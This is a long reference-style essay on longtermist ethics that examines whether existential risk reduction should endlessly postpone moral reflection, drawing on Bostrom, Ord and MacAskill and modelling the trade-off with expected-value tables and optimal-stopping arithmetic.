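# The argument that reducing existential risk should always come before moral reflection

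## Safety first, reflection second: where the argument comes from

The postponement argument in ethics concerns whether humanity should first protect itself from disasters that would end or permanently cripple its future, or first work out what to do with that future. It grows out of longtermism, which in its strong form is the view that the most important thing about today's weightiest decisions is their effect on the far future. Several longtermist philosophers advise humanity to make itself safe first and think hard about its values afterwards. But their reasons for that order, taken to their conclusion, seem to imply that the time for reflection never comes, because humanity can always gain a little more safety, and that gain always looks worth more than starting to reflect.

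### Existential risk, expected value and maxipok

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its chance of a good future. Extinction is the obvious case, but Bostrom lists three other classes. Under this definition, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe, even if people survived under it for millions of years.

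Bostrom sets existential risks apart because of the size of the loss. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much bigger than the gap between peace and the 99% war, because only the last outcome wipes out all later generations. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10^16 more human lives of normal length. If people also settle space and run minds on computers, his lower bound rises to 10^52.

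Bostrom compares uncertain goods with certain ones by their expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results. If one health programme will certainly save 1,000 lives and another has a 1 in 100 chance of saving a million and otherwise saves none, their expected values are 1,000 and 10,000 lives. Someone who maximises expected value picks the second, despite its 99% chance of failing. If 10^16 lives are at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, has an expected value of 10^8 lives, a hundred times a million. This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom states both assumptions and says that one could relax them.

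He draws from this reasoning a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in his essay *Beyond Maxipok*, takes the rule to rest on the idea that most effects of present actions may fade over the centuries but extinction would not, so people can still make a lasting difference by lowering its probability.

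How strictly to follow maxipok is an open question. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), in which William MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule, cites an earlier paper by Bostrom. There he wrote that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In 2013 he was milder, calling maxipok a rule of thumb "at best" because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. The argument for postponing moral reflection needs a rule closer to the earlier, stricter wording.

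### Ord's three phases

Maxipok, the rule of raising the probability of an OK outcome as far as possible, has no end point. The philosopher Toby Ord apparently gave the effort one by making it the first phase of a longer strategy. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is named after his term for the present age, which he dates from the first atomic bomb in 1945. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. His strategy for humanity has three phases: reach existential security, carry out what he calls the Long Reflection, and then achieve humanity's potential.

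Existential security is Ord's term for a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Reaching it requires dealing with the immediate dangers, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire, and building the norms and institutions that keep later fires from ever becoming a serious threat. People can do both kinds of work at the same time.

The second phase begins when humanity reaches this state, so a good deal hangs on how low is low enough. Ord does not ask for zero, which he calls an impossible target. *What is existential security?*, an essay that collects his passages on the subject, includes a worked example. Suppose humanity gets the risk down to 1% per century and holds it there. It would then last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has survived already. Suppose instead that the risk falls by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and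 so on. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries pass, is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%.

The essay adds that the risk need not keep falling if it is tiny enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over the next trillion years is about 1%.

A civilisation on Ord's declining path would seem to count as secure, yet it still faces a total risk of about 9.5%. If it could start from 0.9% and keep the same rate of decline, its chance of lasting for ever would rise by nearly one percentage point, to about 91.4%. A gain of that size is very valuable by Bostrom's arithmetic, and it is still available after the first phase has officially ended.

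Ord's wording leaves open when humanity can move on from reducing existential risk. His phrase "low and stays low" describes a threshold, so humanity could move on once the risk is small. But he also writes that existential security is ultimately "about reducing total existential risk by as many percentage points as possible". On that description, humanity moves on only when no further reduction is possible, which may never happen.

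Ord thinks that once humanity has reached security, it should use a period he calls the Long Reflection to settle which kind of future would be best. The lower-case "long reflection" is now the common name for any such period. If moral questions have true answers, humanity should look for the true one. If they don't, it should look for the answer on which people would converge after ideal reflection. If some disagreements outlast all reasoning, it should choose the future that best reconciles the remaining views. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that goes through these passages, quotes a note in which Ord guesses that this would be worth "centuries (or more)". The blogger also asks who the "we" in Ord's account is, since those who take part in such a discussion may come to regard everyone else as merely unreflective and lose sympathy with them.

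The reflection has to come before the third phase because of the risk of lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state, such as a fixed set of values or rulers, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Ord describes every existential catastrophe as a lock-in to a bad set of futures, but lock-in is a wider idea, since a society could also settle permanently into a mediocre arrangement. Ord asks that humanity be confident enough of the broad shape of its aims before each irreversible step. He does not require it to finish reflecting before it does anything large.

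Ord allows moral reflection to start early but doesn't urge it. He writes that "it would not hurt to begin such reflection now", but that it is not the most urgent task. Security is "the task of our time", and "The rest can wait." The reviewer of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that less can wait, because some philosophy is part of finding the way to safety. One example is how sceptical people should be of probability estimates for events without precedent. A stricter standard of evidence could turn Ord's risk estimate of one in six into one in a thousand. Another is whether it is good to bring happy people into existence, or only bad to bring miserable ones. The answer affects how much effort should go into preventing extinction and how much into preventing a permanent dystopia.

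### MacAskill's version

MacAskill, a philosopher who worked at Oxford alongside Ord, was describing a long reflection in interviews two years before Ord's book came out. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints the main passages. In one, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, and calls that span "absolutely nothing" for a species that may last billions. He compares it to a young person thinking for a while before choosing a career. In another interview, he says of where societies ought to be heading that "the key thing is to punt it", meaning that humanity should first reach a position where it can think about the question for a very long time, perhaps a million years. When the interviewer asks whether so long a wait would waste too much of the universe, MacAskill replies that even a million years is very little given the time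 scales.

In both interviews he said the reflection should wait until extinction risk is "basically zero". This condition is harder to meet than Ord's unless it is read loosely. If it is read strictly, it might never be met, and humanity would keep working on the first stage without anyone having decided against the second.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also puts safety before reflection, and describes the conditions for reflection in more detail. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay critical of the idea, quotes the relevant pages. MacAskill argues that humanity should aim for a stable state in which it is "safe from calamity" and can debate the nature of the good life, and that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before spreading to the stars. He wants a wide range of cultures and fairly free migration between them, because where people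 choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. He would also stop any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest, and discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by those in power.

The essay's author, who writes as Larks, suspects that a society that held back growth and settlement in order to think would think worse, because it would lack contact with hard facts. Larks would run reflection alongside expansion. The proposals collected in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry put the length of the wait at anywhere from centuries to millions of years. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post in favour of the idea, suggests that AI systems might get through more of the thinking in a few years than people could in a thousand. Its author says Ord never meant the Long Reflection as an exact plan.

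### The postponement argument

Ord and MacAskill both say that humanity should begin moral reflection once it is safe enough. But their reasons for putting safety first would still apply then. Those reasons can be written as the following premises.

1. The future could hold vast value, and an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it. (See "Why a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay".)
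2. At any time, some existential risk remains that further effort could cut. (See "How one justified delay becomes an endless one".)
3. Reflection can start later at little cost. (See "Whether reflection can wait without loss".)
4. Effort spent on cutting risk is not available for reflection, and effort spent on reflection is not available for cutting risk. (See the same section.)
5. Humanity should choose whatever has the highest expected value. (See "Whether a tiny cut in risk really has astronomical value".)

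If all five premises hold today, and the available reduction in risk is worth more than the small loss from delaying reflection today, then the next unit of effort should go to safety. None of the premises depends on the date, so the same reasoning applies next year and in ten thousand years, and reflection never begins.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. It is drawn from premises that several authors published for other purposes, and they support some of those premises better than others. The first, from Bostrom, is that the future could be vast. A vast future makes a catastrophe terrible, and if it is vast because it is long, any single year of delay is a tiny share of the whole.

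The second premise goes further than the texts do. Ord and Bostrom both say that some risk may always remain. Bostrom's example is a change in the vacuum of space that began long ago in a remote galaxy and could destroy everything here without warning. But a risk that nobody can remove is no reason to keep trying to remove it. The premise requires that effort can keep reducing the remaining risk, century after century, by a worthwhile amount.

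The best evidence for the third premise is an estimate by Ord. Galaxies move out of humanity's reach every year, but he puts the yearly loss at only about one part in five billion of what humanity could attain. At that rate, a million years of waiting would lose about one part in five thousand. The estimate covers only the resources that drift away, not the possibility that someone locks in bad values while everyone else is working on safety.

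The fourth premise has the least support. Bostrom argues that altruism is too scarce to spread over many causes, and Jordan Arel's essay *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* treats reflection and extinction risk reduction as competing for the same extra effort. But if the Notre Dame reviewer is right that philosophy helps identify which risks matter, some work contributes to both.

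Bostrom's arithmetic relies on the fifth premise. Someone who replaced that premise with a strict reading of maxipok could drop the third premise, because a rule that depends only on the probability of an OK outcome gives no weight to delay unless the delay is itself a catastrophe. "Whether endless delay would itself be an existential catastrophe" discusses that exception.

Lukas Gloor has probably come closest to stating the argument, though he was attacking a version of it. In a 2018 essay that MichaelA quotes at length, Gloor criticises people who would concentrate on extinction risk and leave moral philosophy to future generations. They reason that their descendants will be better placed to decide. Gloor answers that this plan works only if careful, well-meaning thinkers end up in control, and in that case most of the bad futures have already been avoided. He worries more that things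 will pass a point of no return before any such thinkers have a say. But he considers only the present generation leaving moral philosophy to its successors, and does not ask whether those successors, reasoning the same way, would leave it to theirs.

MacAskill has since moved away from the premises. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he argues that there is more room to improve the future by making it better if humanity survives than by making survival more likely. The section "What reflection adds to the value of a surviving future" assesses that claim. Ord would presumably reply that once existential risk is low enough, humanity should move on to reflection. He would still have to explain why a percentage point of safety is worth every effort just before that threshold but not worth delaying reflection by one more year just after it.

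## Why a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay

Putting off moral reflection to work on safety loses some value, because humanity then starts making the best use of its future later. The postponement argument works only if that loss is tiny compared with the gain in safety. Bostrom estimated both in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which opens with an apparent argument for hurrying.

### How many lives a second of delay costs

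Stars are burning now, and nobody uses most of their energy. Bostrom asks how many people could have lived on it. To keep the estimate modest he counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10^13 stars. On one published estimate, a planet-sized computer powered by a star could carry out 10^42 operations per second. A human brain carries out roughly 10^17 or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating convincing surroundings for the mind would not take much more. The supercluster could therefore run

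10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

human minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is around 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also gives an estimate for biological humans. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would mean over 10^13 fewer lives. He sets aside a much higher estimate from another paper, 10^46 lives per century, because it assumes that people could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

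Bostrom moves from lost lives to lost value by making the same assumptions as in 2013 and also assuming that the lives would be worth living. Someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness reaches a similar conclusion, provided that a large part of what they value grows with the number of people who enjoy it.

### The exchange rate between risk and delay

On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom nonetheless concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should put safety before speed, because a civilisation that destroys itself first loses all the later benefits of settlement. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would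 be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

He doesn't spell out the steps, but they are short. Suppose humanity could use the stars for T years, and each year would be worth about the same. A delay of d years loses a share d/T of the future's total value. Cutting the probability of an existential catastrophe by Δp gains a share Δp of it. The delay is worth accepting when

Δp > d/T.

If T is one billion years, cutting the risk by 0.01 balances a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. Bostrom says "over" 10 million years because galaxies last longer than a billion years. To outweigh a one-year delay, the cut in risk only has to exceed one in a billion.

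The number of lives cancels out of this calculation. A second's delay may lose 10^13 lives or 10^29, but the loss from a catastrophe grows in the same proportion, so a reader who dismisses the idea of simulated people can still accept the exchange rate. The rate does depend on T, which is much harder to defend. In Ord's example of a risk held at 1% per century, humanity lasts only about 10,000 years on average. A year's delay would lose one part in 10,000 of that future, and cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only a century's delay. A long future doesn't have to be certain, though. Someone who sees a 1% chance of a billion-year future, and almost no future otherwise, still expects 10 million years on average, so a year's delay loses one part in 10 million.

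A small cut in risk also justifies a much shorter delay if later value counts for less simply because it is later. At a discount rate of 3% per year, a year's delay loses about 3% of the value of everything to come. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects this kind of discounting. He thinks people matter equally whenever they live, and he cites experimental evidence that most people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches others, whatever they feel about the timing of their own benefits. The case for long delays therefore depends on the same impartiality between generations that makes the far future matter.

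### Galaxies, starlight and patience

Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses one part in five billion is based on how many galaxies we could reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent from Earth today could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year each year, measured on a scale that allows for the expansion. When a sphere's radius shrinks by a small fraction, its volume shrinks by about three times that fraction. The region therefore loses 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which is about one part in 5.5 billion, or roughly three galaxies. Ord rounds this fraction up to one part in five billion.

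Waiting 50 million years would shrink the volume of space humanity could reach by only 1%. Waiting a billion years would put about 20% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting ten billion about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, humanity could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group. These proportions hardly change for ships travelling at anywhere between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. On this measure, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, five times as long as if the future lasted only a billion years.

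Ord's figure covers the loss of places we could reach, whereas Bostrom worried about energy wasted during the delay. But starlight may be a small part of the energy a civilisation could use. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole converts 5.7% of its mass into energy. If later engineers can capture that energy, the starlight lost before they arrive hardly matters.

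Waiting might even let humanity do more computation with the same energy, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings and the universe is cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years the background temperature would be a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since nobody may be able to build computers that work in such cold. Even if the full gain were possible, it would depend on saving energy for later, so humanity would still have to reach the galaxies before they recede. The estimate also assumes the standard cosmological model, and Ord says the evidence for that model isn't settled. Without accelerating expansion, a delay might not put galaxies out of reach in this way.

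### Fixed and moving end dates

We have assumed so far that humanity's future ends on a fixed date, such as the death of the stars, so a year's delay leaves one year fewer before it. But a delay might postpone some ends. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some invention, slowing all progress by a year would also postpone that invention by a year.

Ord represents humanity's future as a curve showing how much value it produces at each moment, with the total value given by the area under the curve. A delay shifts the whole curve to the right and fills the gap with more time at the present level. With a fixed end date, humanity gains a year at today's level and loses one at the final level:

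loss ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × years of delay.

With an end date that moves, humanity gets the extra year at today's level and loses nothing at the far end:

gain ≈ present value per year × years of delay.

Suppose the present is worth 1 unit a year, and humanity soon reaches 1,000 units a year and stays there for a million years. The whole future is then worth about a billion units. If the end date is fixed, reaching the higher level a year later loses 999 units, about a millionth of the total. If the end date also moves back a year, the delay adds 1 unit.

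In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord gives examples of threats whose timing doesn't depend on how fast civilisation develops, such as asteroids and the burning out of the sun. Others, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy, may come sooner if it develops faster. He compares advancing progress, when this also brings the end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. A delay would be like adding a track at the start.

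Ord's model delays science, wealth, weapons and moral understanding together. If this also pushes back humanity's end, the delay seems to lose nothing, but that doesn't justify postponing moral reflection alone. Someone who puts off reflection to work on safety doesn't slow technology. If technology advances at its usual pace, a self-inflicted end comes when it would have come anyway, unless the safety work prevents it. Humanity then starts making the best use of the future later, without gaining any time at the end to make up for the delay.

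A delay also means living through another year of danger. If Ord's one-in-six risk for this century is spread evenly, each year carries a risk of about 0.18%. That is nearly two million times the one-billionth of the future's value that a year's delay loses on Bostrom's figures. So when humanity delays something that would itself reduce the risk, as settling other star systems might, the safety gained by waiting has to exceed this added danger. When the choice is between a year of safety work and a year of reflection, humanity lives through the same year either way, so only the difference in risk counts.

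The cost of delay therefore varies a great deal with what one assumes:

| Assumption | Cost of one year's delay | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to galaxies reached | 1 part in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Steady value for a billion years | 1 part in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Steady value for a million years, a typical species' lifespan | 1 part in 1 million | 10,000 years |
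| A 1% risk per century that never falls | 1 part in 10,000 | 100 years |
| Value discounted at 3% per year | 3 parts in 100 | 4 months |

The last column slightly understates the delay worth accepting, because an extra percentage point of survival is a larger proportional gain when survival is less likely. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25% (81/80). With a billion years at stake, that gain is worth a delay of 12.5 million years.

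### Cheap delay also pays for a long reflection

The argument for putting off reflection relies on delay losing very little, which is also a reason to reflect for a very long time. MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate would use up one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, or put one part in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies out of reach. His million-year version would raise those losses to 0.1% and 0.02%. If people chose even slightly better aims as a result, the gain would outweigh the loss. Similarly, Ord thinks waiting a year to set out for the stars is worthwhile if it improves either the chance of getting there or the quality of what people do there by one part in five billion.

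In Ord's framework, a 1% relative increase in the chance of survival is worth as much as making every later moment 1% better than it would have been. The length and scale of the future multiply both values, so that size doesn't determine whether safety or reflection matters more.

The argument for postponing moral reflection only needs to compare a little more safety with starting reflection a year sooner. Suppose that reflection would double the value of a billion-year future, and that humanity will do it eventually. Starting a year later loses about one part in a billion of that value. If a year of safety work lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by one in a million, it gains about a thousand times as much. So although reflection is worth vastly more than that year of safety work, starting it a year sooner is worth much less. The comparison could favor safety again each year until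 the gain from safety falls below the loss from delay.

The comparison depends on humanity eventually doing the moral reflection. Ord counts a lasting improvement at full value only if it would never have happened otherwise, since work that someone else would have done later only brings the benefit forward. If waiting a year adds a one-in-a-million chance that humanity never reflects, the delay has that chance of losing half the future's potential value, which makes its expected loss about 500 times as large as before. Safety work would still come out ahead in this example, where it gained a thousand times the original loss, but a two-in-a-million chance would make the two about equal.

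### People who are already alive

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that everyone who could ever live matters morally. In the 2003 paper he also considers a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, on which obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents future lives. If nobody alive in 2003 would live to see humanity settle space, a sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people living then. Bostrom calls this a large disaster, but one broadly comparable to poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be one important cause among several.

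He thinks, however, that some people now alive might benefit from settlement if scientists learn to stop ageing in time. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could have enormous expected value for them. People who hold the person-affecting view then have a reason to hurry as well as a reason to avoid extinction. Anyone who dies of old age before settlement would miss these benefits.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this view into a model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it and about 1,400 if they survive its launch, because rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing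 everyone is below about 97%, since (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

The answer is less extreme when people can wait for safety to improve, but in the simplest version of his model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. When little risk remains, his formulas imply that another year's wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2.4 percentage points. That is 24 million times the one part in a billion that would justify a year's wait on the impartial view. If the launch risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best launch date is a little over nine years away, when the risk of killing everyone is still about 19%. Someone who counted future generations would wait far longer.

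These sums rule out a 10,000-year reflection before launch, since everyone now alive would die long before it ended. A long reflection after launch would be much less risky for them. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, they would have only about a 0.07% chance of dying during a one-year wait. Over a century, the chance would still be about 7%, so even very long-lived people would have a reason to keep the reflection fairly short if most of the benefits had to wait for it.

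Bostrom hasn't revised the impartial exchange rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves that analysis for future work, and in a footnote he repeats his earlier conclusion that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. In a note at the top of the forum version, he says that the impartial half of the project "might never get done". The paper's recommendation differs from his earlier one because it counts different people, so anyone who accepted the one-in-a-billion rate in 2003 has no new reason to reject it.

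Bostrom sees a danger that a pause on AI could last indefinitely, even among people who lose a lot by waiting. He gives the example of a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the launch date arrives, people may say "not today", and again at the next one. This could happen without anyone being inconsistent, if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and others like them have taken over by the time those decades have passed.

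## How one justified delay becomes an endless one

By Bostrom's estimate, a year's delay is worth accepting whenever a year of safety work cuts existential risk by more than about one part in a billion. The delay becomes endless only if the trade still looks worthwhile every year after that, even though people will presumably do the most effective safety work first and have less to gain from each further year. Bostrom didn't need to ask how long the trade would stay worthwhile, because the delays he considered in *Astronomical Waste* lasted years or decades.

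### A model of the stopping point

The model below is this reference's own illustration, with round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Let R(t) be the existential risk that remains if humanity starts reflecting after t years of safety work. Until then people do only safety work, and afterwards they only reflect, as the postponement argument assumes. Let c be the cost of delay, the share of the future's total value lost for each year by which its best use is postponed. Both numbers are shares of the same total, so as long as they are small we can add them:

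total loss = R(t) + c × t.

Waiting one more year adds c to this loss and takes away whatever the year's safety work achieves. So another year of waiting pays exactly when

R(t) − R(t + 1) > c.

The stopping point is the first year in which this test fails. If the yearly reduction in risk keeps shrinking, the test also fails in every later year, and the stopping point is the date with the smallest total loss.

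The test depends on how much one more year of work would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is. This gives Ord a possible reason to stop putting safety first once humanity reaches existential security. The threshold falls where another year of work no longer adds enough safety, whether the remaining risk is large or small.

### Two waits that end

Take a starting risk R(0) of 10% and a cost of delay of one in a billion, the figure for a future that stays equally valuable for a billion years. Suppose first that each year's work removes 1% of whatever risk is left, so that R(t) = 10% × 0.99^t. The first year of work then cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a million times what the delay costs. After 100 years the remaining risk is 3.7%, and another year's work still gains about 370,000 times its cost. After 1,000 years the ratio is down to about 43. Waiting pays while

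0.001 × 0.99^t > 0.000000001,

which holds until 0.99^t has shrunk to one millionth, after about 1,400 years (1,375, to be more exact). By then the remaining risk is one in ten million. The whole wait has cost a little over one millionth of the future.

That wait is short because the risk shrinks by the same proportion every year. Safety work might instead run into harder and harder problems. Suppose R(t) = 10% / (1 + 0.01t). This curve also starts by falling 1% of itself a year, but it takes 100 years to halve the risk, another 200 to halve it again, and another 400 after that. The yearly fall is close to

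0.001 / (1 + 0.01t)²,

and it drops to one in a billion when 1 + 0.01t reaches 1,000, after about 100,000 years. The remaining risk is then one in 10,000, and the delay has cost about as much again. So two curves that are almost impossible to tell apart in the first decade give waits that differ by a factor of about 70.

The waits also depend on c, though much less in one case than in the other.

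| Cost of one year's delay | Wait if risk falls 1% of itself each year | Wait if R(t) = 10% / (1 + 0.01t) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 (value discounted at 3% per year) | none | none |
| 1 in 1 million | 690 years | 3,100 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1,400 years | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 5 billion (galaxies drifting out of reach) | 1,500 years | 220,000 years |
| 1 in 1 trillion (steady value for a trillion years) | 2,100 years | 3.2 million years |

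If risk falls by a constant percentage each year, making the future ten times as long adds only about 230 years to the wait. If progress slows, it roughly triples the wait. The wait also depends on how much reflection would improve the future. If the improvement were only 1%, a year's delay would lose about a hundredth as much, and the waits in the billion-year row would grow to about 1,800 years with a constant percentage fall and about a million years with slowing progress.

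Some of the risk may be impossible to remove, but that doesn't lengthen the wait. If 5 of the 10 percentage points can't be reduced and the other 5 shrink by 1% of their remaining size each year, the stopping point comes after about 1,300 years, slightly earlier than before, with total risk still at 5%.

The wait is longest when progress is slow but still worth waiting for. With these numbers, if each year's work removed 10% of the remaining risk, the wait would last only about 150 years, because the risk would soon be nearly gone. If it removed less than one part in 100 million, there would be no reason to wait at all. The longest wait, about 37 million years, comes when the risk falls by about one part in 37 million a year. Bostrom found the same pattern in his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favoured an earlier launch and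 fairly slow progress led to the longest delays.

If each year of delay loses the same amount c, though, and c is above zero, no pattern of falling risk can justify waiting indefinitely. Safety work can save at most the 10% that was at risk, and each year of delay loses a billionth of the total value. After 100 million years, delay has lost more than perfect safety would have saved.

However, a society that should have begun reflecting after 1,400 years but waited a million would lose only about 0.1% of the future's value. On these numbers, it would be wrong to wait for ever, but a society could start hundreds of generations late without losing much, so it would have little incentive to start on time.

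### A risk that comes back

In both of those cases, safety work removes danger for good. Some dangers may instead return whenever the work stops, like water in a leaking ship when nobody works the pump. Suppose that safety work keeps the yearly risk close to zero, that the risk returns to about 0.1% a year whenever the work stops, and that nobody can reflect while doing safety work. A century of reflection would then carry a total risk of roughly 10%.

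Suppose that each year humanity can either do another year of safety work, which prevents a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe, or start moral reflection a year earlier, which is worth one part in a billion of the future's value. The safety work is worth a million times more. If the danger never shrinks, the same comparison holds every year, even a million years from now, so reflection never begins.

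But something is wrong with this comparison. A century of reflection that starts next year lets in the same 10% risk as one that starts today, so putting it off only moves the danger to a later date. In the model's terms, R(t) is 10% for every t. The yearly fall is zero, and waiting a while before reflecting is worse than reflecting now. Humanity's real choice is between reflecting at once and never reflecting at all. If reflection would make the future better by a proportion g, then reflecting is the better choice when

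0.9 × (1 + g) > 1,

that is, when g is more than about 11%. If reflection would double the value of the future, it would easily be worth the risk. An endless wait is right only if reflection adds less than about 11%, or if the exposure is much longer. In MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate, at 0.1% a year and with nobody working on safety, humanity's chance of surviving to hear the conclusion would be about one in 22,000. Staying at the pump for ever would then be better unless reflection made the future more than 22,000 times as good.

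Ord expects the work of reducing existential risk to continue. In a passage quoted in *What is existential security?*, he says that humanity has to bring this century's risk very low and "then keep gradually reducing it from there as the centuries go on". He must be assuming that this work won't always need everyone's effort, because otherwise his second phase, the Long Reflection, could never begin.

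According to the same essay, some actions lower the risk in many later periods, such as improving our understanding of existential risk or building institutions to manage it. Risk per century could then keep falling with a constant amount of effort. Technology might also reach a ceiling, after which new inventions would stop bringing new dangers. According to the essay's abstract, however, even a very low yearly risk makes a catastrophe practically certain in the long run if it stays constant. Some people will therefore probably always need to work on safety, but this would justify postponing moral reflection endlessly only if it required everyone.

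### A delay that costs nothing

The other way to get an endless wait is to set c to zero. The test then becomes R(t) − R(t + 1) > 0, so any fall in risk, however small, justifies another year. The waits that ended after 1,400 and 100,000 years now never end, because neither curve ever stops falling. On the curve that falls by 1% of itself each year, another year of work after the first 10,000 would cut the risk by about 2 × 10^-47, which would still be enough to justify the delay.

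Nobody defends exactly zero as an estimate of the value lost to delay, but some principles imply it. A strict reading of maxipok does, since it gives no weight to delay. The assumption that the future lasts forever at a steady value, without discounting, also implies it. As the length of the future grows without limit, the share lost in any one year shrinks towards zero.

If delay itself does no harm (c = 0) and the risk keeps falling without ever reaching zero, there is no best year to start reflecting. Waiting another year is always better, but never starting means gaining nothing from reflection. Philosophers and economists have studied several puzzles like this. The problem doesn't arise if the risk reaches zero on some date. If safety work cut the 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points every year, the risk would be gone after a century, and there would be no reason to wait longer even with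 c = 0.

So the argument justifies postponing reflection for ever only if delay loses nothing and the risk never stops falling, or if people must work for ever to hold the risk down and that work leaves no time to reflect. Under other assumptions of this kind, the same premises justify a wait that is finite but possibly very long. A defender of the postponement argument might be satisfied with that, since for anyone alive now, waiting 100,000 years is much the same as waiting for ever. A critic who shows only that the wait would end hasn't shown that reflection should start soon.

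### Looking one step ahead

The test of whether one more year is worth it comes from the theory of optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics about choosing when to act based on what one has seen so far. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, an online textbook, gives examples such as selling a house while new offers come in each day, or deciding when to stop testing software and release it. Each problem specifies a payoff for stopping at each stage and a separate payoff for never stopping. The house seller pays for every further offer, so never stopping is infinitely bad. For someone who watches repeated coin tosses and can stop at any time to collect the proportion of heads so far, the payoff for never stopping is one half, because the proportion settles there. The postponement argument counts the loss from a year's delay and treats every later year as another delay of the same kind, but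 it includes no value for never reflecting.

The test is the one-step look-ahead rule, under which you stop as soon as the payoff for stopping now is at least as good as the expected payoff for going on one more stage and stopping then. A later chapter of the textbook, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, explains why the rule is more reliable when it has you go on than when it has you stop. Going on is then right, provided that a best plan exists, because you know of one plan that goes on and does at least as well as stopping. But if the rule has you stop, it may miss a better payoff further ahead. In the chapter's example, the payoffs run 1, 0, 2, and then 0 for ever. The rule compares 1 with 0, so you stop at once and never reach the 2.

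Safety work could easily follow this pattern. Imagine a 50-year programme that achieves nothing until it is finished and then cuts existential risk from 10% to 5%. Someone who looks one year ahead sees a small loss from waiting and no gain, and starts reflecting. Someone who looks 50 years ahead sees five percentage points of safety for a delay that loses 50 parts in a billion, a million times less. The first person stops waiting too early, so correcting the mistake makes the delay longer. Critics of the postponement argument therefore need more than the objection that it looks only a year ahead.

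The one-step rule is reliable in the monotone case, which the mathematicians Chow and Robbins introduced in 1961. In such a problem, once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met at every later stage, whatever happens in the meantime. If there is also a final deadline, the rule is optimal. Without a deadline it usually still is, but one has to check that adding a sufficiently distant deadline would make almost no difference to the result.

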